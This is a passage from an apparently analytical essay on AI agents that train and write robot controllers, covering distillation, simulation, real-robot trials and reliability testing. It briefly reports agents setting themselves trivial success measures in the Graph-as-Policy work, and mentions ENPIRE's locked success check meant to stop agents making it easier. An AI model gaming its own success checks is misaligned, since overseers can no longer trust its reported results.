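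The scores may be equal because Astra's runs were as useful as human demonstrations, or because the last 20 demonstrations added little, whoever made them. Kim and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by training a policy on the 20 human demonstrations alone, but they did not. They also had not yet trained a policy entirely on generated runs. π0.5 had already learned from a great deal of robot data, so Astra's runs were adding to an existing skill. On the lid, where Astra had struggled most, the mixed policy succeeded in 15% of attempts and the human-trained one in 10%, so a better teacher might not have been enough there.

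In simulation, Li and colleagues trained students only on a general model's runs. They used 107 successful runs by Gemini with its measuring tools, across 43 versions of the tasks. One student was Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller language model that learned to call the same tools. It succeeded in 44.2% of attempts from new starting positions and in 13.9% on task versions it had not trained on. Without this training, it had never succeeded. *Show-Harness* (2026) also adapts small open models to control robots, with a few GPU-hours of training.

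These students are cheaper agents, but they still control the robot by choosing one tool call at a time. Li and colleagues' other students, which learned the arm's movements directly from the same runs, are closer to what the argument needs:

| Student trained on the same 107 runs | New starting positions | New versions of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, calling measuring tools | 44.2% | 13.9% |
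| OpenVLA | 30.2% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, predicting movements from images and depth | 0% | 0% |

The teacher succeeded in 77.2% of its attempts, so most of its skill did not carry over to the VLAs. Too little data may be the main reason. The runs contain about 34 minutes of arm movement, or two or three examples for each version of a task, whereas Kim and colleagues used 40 per task. The VLAs also lacked the measuring tools that Gemini used, so an imitation gap may have contributed, although the one student that received depth data as well as images did worst. More runs would be easy to generate in simulation, and researchers could use DAgger to get Gemini's actions for the states the students reach, but Li and colleagues trained only on the recorded successes.

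### Getting a teacher through tools

A model that uses tools to build a controller doesn't need to know the right movement in each state. It can evidently write a rule for balancing even if it can't carry out that rule by choosing each motor command itself. In Berman and colleagues' results for the four-legged robot, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 were far behind the best models when they commanded the motors directly, but the Python controllers they wrote were about as good as the best models'. The best of these controllers kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, close to the full length of the test.

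Written controllers can also be brittle. In tests where the robot sometimes started on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. Toloka had Astra write a conventional program for its two-armed robot. The program found the objects with an image-recognition network, built a three-dimensional scene and planned the arm's path. It succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, compared with 90% when Astra controlled the robot directly in the same scenes. According to Toropov, the program usually identified the right object but failed on almost every awkward shape, such as a clamp, because somebody would have had to anticipate each case.

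Training a policy by RL would avoid the need to anticipate every case by hand, but in July the models were not good at it. Nearly all of them did worse with a self-trained policy than with a written controller. Berman and colleagues attribute this to the number of connected choices involved, from the reward to the length of training. The exception was a new pinball-like game, in which a model moves flippers to keep a ball in the air. GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for this game, although it did poorly with the other interfaces.

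The limits on training were also tight. By default, the models could run at most 32 simulations in parallel, while Figure used more than 200,000 to train its balancing network. The default limits also capped networks at 200,000 parameters and sessions for the legged robots at four hours. The July result is therefore good evidence that those models were poor RL engineers under these limits, but weaker evidence about what a model could do with a laboratory's resources.

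A general model can also start from an existing policy. In July, Berman and colleagues let each model accept, change or replace the actions proposed by a VLA called MolmoAct. On the standard LIBERO tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some weaker models because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do, however, Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

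With Astra as the supervisor, the combination often beats the policy alone. Galbot's researchers let it review proposals from π0.5 in three sets of simulated tasks:

| Tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: mostly one-armed picking and placing | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: ten two-armed tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Handling objects with robotic fingers | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

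The last row gives average scores out of 100, and the RoboDojo score for π0.5 alone comes from published results, not a matched run. On RoboDojo, Astra generated or corrected only 14% of the movements, so most of the physical skill came from π0.5. Astra and π0.5 together could produce better examples for training the next version of π0.5 than either could alone, much as search and policy improve each other in expert iteration. But for controlling fingers, the combination works only because people had already supplied 100 demonstrations of each task.

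A general model can also train networks to do what it can't. *Harness²* (2026) argues that text and code can't provide the precise perception and reliable contact that fine manipulation needs, so a network has to learn them. One agent trains perception networks on simulator labels for the states the robot actually reaches, and another model uses those networks to take measurements while it controls the robot. The simulator supplies the exact positions that the general model can't read from an image. A teacher for a fast policy could be built the same way, with the agent writing the training code and the simulator providing the physical knowledge.

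## AI agents that build robot controllers

A coding agent can build a controller for a robot without knowing how the robot should move. It needs the skills of a robotics engineer, such as connecting to the hardware, setting up a simulator, running experiments and working out why an attempt failed. Premise 6 is that an AI can do this work within hours or days. Language models at first did only single steps of it, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026 they did much more.

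### From writing rewards to running experiments

In Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model wrote the reward function for RL. RL then trained a policy in a simulator, and the model used the training statistics to revise the reward function. According to *ENPIRE*, the simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute, so repeating the cycle took little time. A follow-up, DrEureka, also had the model choose the ranges for domain randomisation. But the model made all its revisions in simulation, and the researchers tried the policy on a robot only afterwards. People also had to build the simulated task, connect the reward to the training code and manage the runs.

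*Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, by Ha, Florence and Song (2023), is closer to the argument about distillation. A language model broke a task into steps, and conventional planners found the grasps and arm movements for each step in simulation. The model also wrote code to check whether a step had succeeded, so the robot could retry if it hadn't. The researchers then trained a fast policy on the successful runs, and it also learned to retry. The teacher combined a general model with a planner, as premise 5 requires, but people designed the process.

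### Writing a program instead of training a policy

Many of the newer agents write a program that controls the robot, as in CaP-X, instead of training a network. The program can include checks and retries. For example, if the gripper's fingers close beside a plate's rim and grasp nothing, the program can have the gripper try another side.

The model does its slow reasoning before the arm starts to move. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, measured how much this matters on three tasks in which a robot shows an object's barcode to a scanner and puts the object away. Suppose the arm moves for $m$ seconds per attempt. A model that chooses every movement makes $n$ calls of $c$ seconds each. A model that writes a program takes $w$ seconds once, and the program serves $k$ attempts. The average times per attempt are

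$$T_{\text{step by step}} = nc + m, \qquad T_{\text{program}} = \frac{w}{k} + m .$$

In the tests, $n$ was about 30 and $c$ about 80 seconds, so the robot waited about 40 minutes per attempt, over 50 times as long as it spent moving. None of the 15 attempts finished in the time allowed. Writing a program took about 30 seconds, and all three programs completed their test runs. If one program is used for 100 attempts, the wait averages 0.3 seconds per attempt. The comparison favours programs somewhat, because they could call functions that an agent had spent hours developing.

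Like writing a program, distillation moves slow reasoning out of the control loop, but it needs the right action for many thousands of states. To write a program, the model needs only a procedure that leads to the goal. The program can measure where the plate is and calculate a grasp, even for a new position. It can also call a motion planner during the task, so it keeps some of the search that a distilled policy loses. An engineer can read the program and change a single line, whereas changing a network usually means retraining it.

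However, a program can run only as fast as the functions it calls. The arm may have to stop while a network finds the plate or a planner computes a path. Between those calls, the program usually leaves the motion to a conventional controller that follows a target. This is good enough for picking up a plate that is lying still, but less suitable for a plate that has started to slip, or for balance, where Figure replaced more than 100,000 lines of code with a network.

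Programs also fail in situations that their author didn't anticipate, as Toloka's did with awkwardly shaped objects. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested written programs on a real arm and found that some errors ended the attempt because the programs had little recovery logic. An agent can cover more cases by testing more of them. In *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026), an agent practised turning over 24 objects in simulation and kept revising its program's grasps, strategies and recovery steps. People supplied a 3D model of every object.

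An agent that writes code to control a robot can still end up making the decisions while the robot runs. *TAMPAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose entire program looked at the scene, carried out one action and looked again. The agent ran this program up to 179 times per attempt and made all the important decisions itself between runs. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which an agent has to write one program that solves a family of problems.

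A program can also serve as the teacher for a network. Li and colleagues report that some researchers already train policies on programs' successful runs. An agent that did this with its own programs would have built both the slow teacher and the fast student.

### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Before an agent can build anything for a new robot, it has to get the robot to respond. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI could help with this. Eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

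Connecting to the robot and its sensors was surprisingly hard. There were several ways to do it, and some online instructions were wrong. The team without Claude abandoned the easiest method too early and eventually needed a hint. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it, but not bring it back. Claude Opus 4.1, the model at the time, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck on the connection.

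Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, while the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. A fifth task brought the model's total to about 12 minutes, averaged over three trials. Opus 4.7 wrote a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

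The human teams were beginners on this robot, so an experienced roboticist would have narrowed the gap. Even so, an agent can connect to a new machine and get usable sensor data in minutes.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but controlled the pushes poorly. People steering the robot by hand could watch the ball drift and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved building a policy for the robot's motors. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the software around a controller, but provides little evidence about the fast controllers that distillation produces.

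### Training neural policies in simulation

*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could train such controllers. The user supplies a simulator and a description of the task, including the objects and the measure of success. Agents then install the software, build the simulated task, write a reward, train a policy by RL and adjust the settings. Each stage must pass automatic checks before the next begins. For example, the system sends random commands to a simulated arm and compares the arm's movements with them, which catches errors that would otherwise ruin the training.

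The researchers had the system train policies for four tasks in each of four simulators, then made ten attempts at each task on real robots:

| Simulator used for training | Stacking cubes | Putting an object in a drawer | Lifting a box with two arms | Grasping with a robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | 89% / 5 of 10 | 94% / 6 of 10 | 100% / 8 of 10 | 97% / 9 of 10 |
| ManiSkill | 94% / 6 of 10 | 65% / 4 of 10 | 100% / 8 of 10 | 93% / 7 of 10 |
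| Genesis | 94% / 6 of 10 | 78% / 4 of 10 | 94% / 8 of 10 | 97% / 7 of 10 |
| MJLab | 22% / 1 of 10 | 12% / 0 of 10 | 100% / 2 of 10 | 0% / 0 of 10 |

The first figure in each cell is the success rate in simulation and the second is the result on the real robot. With three of the simulators, the policies worked in most real attempts, but much less often than in simulation. In MJLab, the agents struggled to find physical settings that kept the robot stable. Even the box-lifting policy, which never failed in that simulator, succeeded only twice on the real robot. People also helped with the transfer by recording real motions for the system to match its simulator to, giving feedback on how much to vary the physics, and connecting the policy to the robot.

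For a simple simulated task, pushing a cube, HARBOR's whole process took 44 minutes and cost about $71. Over ten runs of five stages each, HARBOR passed 48 of the 50 stages. The same language model without HARBOR's structure passed 29 and took about three hours.

Much of the difference came from knowledge already in the system. Agents wrote a working reward in 9 of 10 runs when they had its templates, reference material and human advice, but in only 2 of 10 without them. This may help explain why models did so badly at training their own policies in "Claude plays robotics". Agents can also build up this knowledge themselves. The first reward for stacking cubes took four hours to develop, while a later run that used notes from earlier runs took 30 minutes.

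*From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCoach, an agent system that does a similar job for imitation learning as well as RL. The agent edits the training code, starts a run, and reads error messages and training curves. A vision-language model also reviews videos of the robot and describes what went wrong, such as a jerky approach that knocked the object aside. The agent can then continue from its latest version, return to an earlier one or start again.

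Across 32 simulated tasks and seven language models, the resulting policies succeeded in 73% of attempts on average. Code that human experts had published with the simulators succeeded in 60%, and code that the same models wrote in one go, without seeing any results, succeeded in 39%. People could do better than the published code. On one task, inserting a peg from the side, that code never succeeded, while the best of the seven models reached 94%.

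On four real-robot tasks, RoboCoach raised the average success rate from 51% with a human-designed setup to 68%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 10 or 18 attempts per task. At one of the two laboratories, each method trained for nine hours on eight graphics processors. The agent improved how an existing policy learned from data, which is easier than producing the data. People had provided the robot recordings for training, including 90 real runs for each of two tasks. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), which retrains its policies in rounds, also keeps drawing half of its training examples from the original demonstrations.

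*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a longer project in which Claude ran more than 70 experiments to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk on rough ground. A person set broad directions, such as which two training methods to try. Claude read the logs, changed rewards, started jobs on four graphics processors and killed those that had frozen.

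The agent's most useful discovery was that simulation runs were freezing because the ground contained boxes and stairs. It found this after testing several explanations. It switched to smoother slopes and rough patches, then borrowed four reward terms from a public project. In the best run, the robot lasted the full time in 97% of episodes, and the agent reproduced the result several times.

This was sensible troubleshooting, but it made the task easier because the final policy never had to climb a stair. A person would need to decide whether that was acceptable. The study didn't include tests on a real robot, so its results can't show whether the policy would walk on one.

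### Experiments on real robots

ENPIRE's agents first automate judging each attempt and putting the objects back, two jobs that people normally do on a real robot. Each robot has two six-joint arms, and the policies run at 30 Hz.

In the first stage, agents and people build the experimental setup together. People give the agents a few minutes of recordings showing success and failure, say how accurate and fast the success check must be, and assess the results. The agents write three pieces of software:

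- **Safety limits** end an attempt if the arm leaves a permitted region.
- **A success check** decides whether the task is complete. For putting a pin in a hole, it combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and the force on it.
- **A reset routine** prepares the next attempt. It puts the robot straight at the hardest part of the task, for example with the pin already held above the hole.

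The agents can't change this setup in the second stage, so they can't raise their scores by making the success check easier. They receive basic training code and a target, such as 50 successes in a row. Without human help, they read research papers, choose a method, train or write a controller, test it on the robot and try to improve it. They may use behaviour cloning, RL, a written program or a combination.

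The reported success rate reached 99% on tasks that included inserting pins and cutting a cable tie. But a run counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the reported rate would be

$$1-(1-p)^8 ,$$

which is 99% when $p$ is only about 44%. Real retries aren't independent, since the robot can react to what went wrong, and the researchers argue that recovering from a mistake is part of the skill. Still, the figure doesn't mean that the robot inserts a pin at the first try 99 times out of 100. A factory that can't spare the time for retries would need to know the rate for single tries.

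Physical testing was also harder than simulation. In Push-T, an arm slides a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three coding agents wrote programs that solved a simulated version, two of them in about two hours. Two of the three failed on the real task because friction and the block's movements varied between attempts. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged agents to combine programs with learned policies.

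Using more robots shortened the work, though not in proportion to their number. Going from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two. For inserting pins, it fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents shared code and copied each other's successful ideas. In a team's run on the pin task, keeping the RL policy close to the behaviour it had cloned raised average success by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes to the training settings and the controller added about one point each.

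These times don't include the first stage, which produces a working setup. The agents could reuse some of what they learned, since a written summary of the pin experiments helped a new team learn to seat a graphics card in its socket. People still have to do their part of the first stage for each new kind of task.

ENPIRE gives the most direct evidence for the engineering half of premise 6. Its agents chose the method, trained neural policies and tested them on hardware within hours. But the policies learned by trial and error and from recorded behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could distil a planner.

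### Practising in simulation first

SimEX reduces the number of real-world attempts by having the agent practise in a simulator it builds itself. People provide a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects, a model of the robot and a library of 3D shapes. The agent then develops a toolbox, which consists of a file of functions for seeing and moving and a written guide to using them. For each new task, a language model reads the toolbox and writes a short program.

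The agent improves the toolbox in a cycle:

1. It invents 24 to 32 test situations, perhaps with heavier objects or different positions, and writes a success check for each.
2. It runs them and picks one weakness.
3. It builds about ten tasks that expose this weakness and revises the toolbox until performance improves. It also repeats a few older tasks to make sure that the changes haven't broken anything.
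4. It tests broadly again and looks for the next weakness.

Four versions of the toolbox develop in parallel. On the barcode tasks, each version took about 5.4 hours of the agent's thinking time, not counting the simulations.

The agent then gets five attempts on the real robot for each task. After each attempt, it replays the program in the simulator and corrects the simulator if the replay doesn't match what happened on the robot. It then writes four possible repairs to the program, each based on a different explanation of the failure, and tests them in simulation before the next real attempt. A person resets the scene between attempts. The five attempts take about ten minutes of robot time.

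In the real-world tasks, the robot succeeded in all 10 attempts at putting four plates into a tote, 8 of 10 at folding a towel in half, and 8 of 10 at scanning and putting away two objects. For the plates, the program learned to choose which side of a plate to grasp based on how close the plate was to the tote.

The few practice attempts mattered a lot in tests that used a second simulator in place of the real robot. On the barcode tasks, toolboxes taken straight from the first simulator succeeded in 1% of attempts. Five practice attempts with direct repairs raised this to 58%, and testing the repairs in the first simulator before applying them raised it to 85%. The first simulator was too inaccurate to produce a finished controller but accurate enough to help the agent choose between repairs. A network trained in that simulator might have learned the simulator's errors more deeply, because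 it would contain thousands of precise responses to the wrong physics.

None of the competing methods succeeded in more than 3 of 30 real attempts. One was a version of ENPIRE that Hu and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison. This version had only the same five practice attempts and edited a program, whereas the original runs for hours, resets itself and can train neural policies. The result shows that five practice attempts are too few without a simulator, but not that SimEX would beat the original ENPIRE.

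The same comparison included a rebuilt version of ASPIRE, another system that writes programs. ASPIRE records every call a program makes to the robot's cameras and motors, with images from before and after. If the gripper closes beside a pot's handle, the agent can see that the program aimed at the middle of the pot, correct the program and retest it. It saves the lesson in a library for later tasks. According to Li and colleagues, the recordings and the library together raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%, and a search over alternative programs added another 10 percentage points. The rebuilt version, limited to five practice attempts on a real robot, succeeded in 2 of 30 trials.

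Graph-as-Policy (*GaP*; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley and its partners, gives programs a stricter structure. Agents assemble a controller from a library of 51 skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp or moving the arm. Links between the skills specify what information passes between them and what happens after a failure. Agents sometimes invented skills or set themselves trivial measures of success, which is one reason for the structure and for keeping writing and testing separate. The system is meant for workplaces where the robot and its surroundings stay the same and the range of objects and positions is already known.

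*减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later test in which the robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a real robot doing the task, and in under an hour Astra built a simulation that reproduced it, including how the sponge deforms. The agents then wrote a program and improved it in simulation, and the real robot wiped the rod. In one test the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over, and the agents used a video of the accident to correct both the simulation and the program.

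The method is also in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, had agents analyse its data and update the robots' behaviour. About 30% of its US robots have the update. The company's tests indicate that the update lets each robot sort over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 41 a day, which is a modest improvement to a system that already worked.

### What the agents did and what people supplied

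| System | What it produced | What people supplied | Real robot | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Fetch, 2026 | Programs | Cable connection, prompt, approvals | Yes | 9 min 35 s for four tasks | Used the sensors and steered the robot, but didn't fetch the ball |
| ENPIRE | Neural policies and programs | Example recordings, feedback on the setup, basic training code | Yes | One robot: about 5 hours for Push-T, over 1.5 for pins | Up to 99% within eight tries |
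| SimEX | Programs | Photograph, object descriptions, 3D shapes, scene resets | Yes | 5.4 hours of thinking per toolbox, then 31 minutes of thinking and 10 on the robot | 26 of 30 |
| ASPIRE | Programs | Functions for seeing and moving | Not for this result | – | 14% to 62%, plus 10 points from search |
| HARBOR | Neural policies | Simulator, task description, advice, recorded robot motions | Yes | 44 minutes for a simple simulated task | 28 of 40 real attempts after training in IsaacLab |
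| RoboCoach | Neural policies | Task description, existing code, robot recordings | Yes | Nine hours of training at one laboratory | 51% to 68% on real robots |
| Quadruped study | Neural policy | Broad directions | No | More than 70 experiments | Robot lasted the full time in 97% of episodes |
| Graph-as-Policy, wiping | Program | Video of the task, simulation software, skill library | Yes | Under an hour to build the simulator | Wiped the rod |

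The times measure different things, so they don't rank the systems.

In nearly every case the agents did the programming, while people defined the task, connected the robot, supplied object models or recordings, or put the objects back after each attempt. Project Fetch tested whether an agent could connect to an unfamiliar robot, but left out the motor policy. The other experiments tested whether agents could build a controller once people had prepared the robot or simulator. No agent started with a newly unpacked robot and finished with a reliable fast policy.

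These experiments also did not include the full distillation process, in which an agent would write a planner, run it in simulation, train a student on its decisions and move the student to hardware. Agents have done much of this work in separate projects. SimEX's agents built simulators and wrote programs that could serve as teachers, while the agents in HARBOR and ENPIRE trained neural policies that ran on real robots. People had already combined a language model, a planner and a distilled policy in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*. An agent that carried out the full process would mostly be combining familiar steps, although an error in one step could be hard to trace once it appeared in another.

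It is also unclear whether an agent would choose distillation if a program worked well enough. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that in most studies researchers decide in advance whether the agent will write control code or train a policy, and that ENPIRE is one of the few in which the agent chooses. For moving plates, a written program already works well enough that a distilled policy is unnecessary. An agent has more reason to train a network for tasks that need a rapid response to contact.

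Better language models are already improving the results. Hu and colleagues raised success on the simulated barcode tasks from 67% to 82% by replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra throughout SimEX. RoboCoach used models from before GPT-5.5, and HARBOR's detailed tests used Claude Opus 4.7, so their results probably understate how well newer agents would train neural policies. Even with a better model, people still have to do the resets, which take up a larger share of the total time as programming gets faster.

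## How long a new controller takes

Premise 6 also makes a claim about time, that an AI could finish a new controller within hours or days. ENPIRE, SimEX and Project Fetch reported times from minutes to hours, but each left out part of the job. A rough sum for the whole job is

$$T = T_{\text{connect}} + T_{\text{simulator}} + T_{\text{teacher}} + K\,(T_{\text{train}} + T_{\text{trials}} + T_{\text{repair}}) + T_{\text{check}} .$$

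The first three terms are the time to get the robot responding, build a simulation of it and produce examples for the student. The AI then does $K$ rounds of training, trials on the robot and repairs. The last term is the time to test whether the finished controller is reliable enough to use.

$K$ is rarely 1. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) explains that each trial on hardware tends to expose something the simulator got wrong, such as a sensor error. Engineers then have to correct the simulator and train the policy again.

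### What faster AI can and can't shorten

A faster AI would spend less time writing code and diagnosing failures. More computers shorten training, and also labelling when the teacher is a planner. Neither speeds up physical events, such as a plate falling or a motor warming up, so trials and the final check still take as long as the robot takes to move. Only more robots shorten them. Part of the simulator work has the same limit, because measuring joint friction requires moving the real joints.

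Building the simulator has traditionally been slow. Tuning an accurate one can take months, and engineers often have to repeat the work for each new task (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025, *SLAC*). Agents can now do some of this quickly. In their survey of how agents test programs in the physical world, Li and colleagues describe PyRUA-DataFarm, in which a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one recorded run of the real robot. The agent then writes a program that performs the task and generates training examples. Setting up a task cost $21 in model fees on average, and each further example cost 80 cents. On five real two-armed tasks, policies trained on 100 of these examples succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on 100 teleoperated examples.

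Simulations built by agents also contain mistakes. In another project that Li and colleagues describe, one agent used only movements the robot could make to try to break simulations that other agents had built. It found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. Any defect that remains until the hardware trials can require another round.

Collecting teacher data for a narrow task can be quick, even when people produce the data. In *Res-HIL* (2026), collecting 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 minutes for fitting a vent and 60 minutes for handling a cable.

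### Training in simulation

Training has sped up more than any other part. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier policies that took 82 to 120 hours to learn to walk over difficult terrain, using sensors that measured the ground ahead. The paper's method trained the four-legged ANYmal robot on a single workstation graphics processor in under 4 minutes for flat ground and under 20 minutes for slopes, stairs and obstacles. The resulting policies also worked on the real robot.

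The speed came from simulating thousands of robots at once and keeping both the physics and the learning on the graphics processor. In one configuration they tested, each of 1,500 updates used 98,304 steps of experience, at 50 steps a second. That amounts to

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 98{,}304}{50} \approx 2.9 \text{ million seconds},$$

or 34 days of walking for one real robot.

Humanoid controllers took longer to train until Seo and colleagues trained them for two robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The simulated robots walked on rough ground while the program pushed them at random and varied their mass and friction. The researchers then ran the controllers on the physical robots. Their training method stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas the standard method discards experience after each update.

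In November 2026, *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters) cut the training time for a similar G1 walking task to 46 seconds on four H100 data-centre processors, or 2.5 minutes on one. The policy learns inside a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next state. Because this network is differentiable, the program can calculate how to change the policy to earn more reward over the next second. It therefore needs only an eighth as many simulator steps as Seo and colleagues' method. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested the policies only in simulation, on ground that varies in height by a few centimetres.

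These times exclude most of the preparation. Bohlinger and Peters leave out start-up and compilation, which take between 20 seconds and 3 minutes. Rudin and colleagues had already chosen nine reward terms, measured the sensor noise on the real robot and trained a network to imitate its unusual motors. Finding the 46-second recipe also took experiments. In an earlier version, the policy sank into a crouch after about 45 minutes of training and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. Bohlinger and Peters fixed this by having half of the simulated robots act without exploration noise. An AI working on a similar humanoid could reuse all of this, but a robot with an unfamiliar body might need its own experiments.

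Such experiments can take much longer than a single training run. In Eurekaverse, a language model writes terrain programs for training a four-legged robot. A full search costs about $15 in model fees, according to Li and colleagues, but evaluating the terrain takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors because the system trains policies on it, eight at a time over five rounds. A newer system, InterEvolve, tests candidate rewards on an existing general policy for humanoids instead of training a new policy for each reward. Its searches take about 2.1 hours on one processor for each family of tasks.

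Soft objects used to be far slower to simulate. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) redesigned the physics software for graphics processors, and their simulator, *FLASH*, can handle over 3 million degrees of freedom at 30 frames a second on one RTX 5090. They report training policies in minutes to fold towels and clothes, using only simulated data, and then running them on real robots. The abstract gives no success rates. However, *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) compared several cloth simulators and chose FLASH, both to train its system and to let a sampling planner test actions while the robot works. Cloth is therefore less of an obstacle to fast training than it was, though Hu and colleagues still list sponges, marker ink and pouring water as very hard to simulate accurately.

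### Learning on the real robot

An AI could also skip the accurate simulator and train on hardware. In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot learned in one hour to roll off its back, stand up and walk. It learned a world model from its own movements and practised inside that model. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without a world model.

Robot arms can learn precise tasks almost as fast, but with more help. HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), starts with a few demonstrations, and a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. Its policies eventually reached 100% success without corrections. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, compare its training with that of similar systems:

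| System and task | Variation in starting position | Demonstrations | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, inserting a circuit board | Arm: 10 × 10 cm | 20 | 20 min |
| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | Object: 4 cm and 10° | 20, plus corrections | 1.25 h |
| ConRFT, inserting a wheel | Object: 2 cm | 30, plus corrections | 1 h |
| RL-100, juicing an orange | Object: 29 × 20 cm | 109 | 31.5 h |

The times in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differ and each team counted robot time in its own way. The shortest times come from tasks with little variation. Ankile and colleagues tested the effect of variation in a simulated task in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg. HIL-SERL succeeded in 94% of attempts when the nut started in a narrow strip and the peg stayed still, but in 2% when both could start almost anywhere on the tabletop.

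With widely varied positions and 160 minutes of training, the newer method in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) averaged 75% success on three real tasks, compared with 40% for HIL-SERL. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person's corrections with automatic ones. Its method reached 100% success at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, though nothing in those scenes varied between attempts.

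SLAC uses a rough simulator to make practice on hardware safer and shorter. In simulation, the robot learns a set of short movements that each affect mainly one thing, such as the camera's direction or the base's position. It then learns the task on hardware by choosing among these movements, so the simulator needs only approximate shapes. With under an hour of practice on hardware and no demonstrations, a two-armed mobile robot learned tasks such as sweeping up rubbish.

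Recording an hour of robot practice can take much longer than an hour. Ankile and colleagues timed one session of 200 episodes in which a robot threaded a cable through clips. The session lasted about 5.2 hours but produced 104 minutes of recorded motion. Much of the remaining time went to putting objects back and to operator pauses.

Choosing which positions to practise from can save some of this time. One policy succeeded in 86% of attempts, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. On three real tasks, practising more from positions where the policy had failed and using a network to score possible actions together raised final success by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method of learning from corrections.

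### How many trials a reliable controller needs

If a controller fails in a share $p$ of trials, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. After a perfect run, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 consecutive successful trials. At two minutes each, that is 10 hours on one robot or 75 minutes on eight. Two minutes is realistic for a robot arm. Ankile and colleagues' session averaged 94 seconds per episode with a person resetting the scene. Li and colleagues cite an automatic test station that ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, with three human interventions.

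Many published tests are much shorter. By the same formula, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 perfect trials and 5.8% after 50. ENPIRE's agents worked towards 50 successes in a row, so a controller that met this target could still fail about once every 17 attempts.

A controller also has to fail much less than 1% of the time to have a good chance of passing the 300-trial test. If it fails once in 200 attempts, its chance of having no failures in 300 trials is $0.995^{300}$, or 22%. At one failure in 1,000, the chance is 74%. After a failure near the end, the AI would have to repair the controller and run a new test.

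For walking, the length of each trial also matters. Bohlinger and Peters report falls in fewer than 1% of simulated 20-second episodes with frequent pushes. At 1%, the robot would fall almost twice an hour. Ten hours of real walking without a fall would show that the robot falls less than about once every three hours, which is not reliable enough for a robot working alone in a warehouse.

This calculation assumes that trials are independent and resemble the job. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that trials sharing a setup or an operator may be correlated. Testing the arm on 300 plates in the same afternoon light gives little evidence of how it will perform at night. Jobs that require higher reliability also need far more trials. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 100 hours on one robot.

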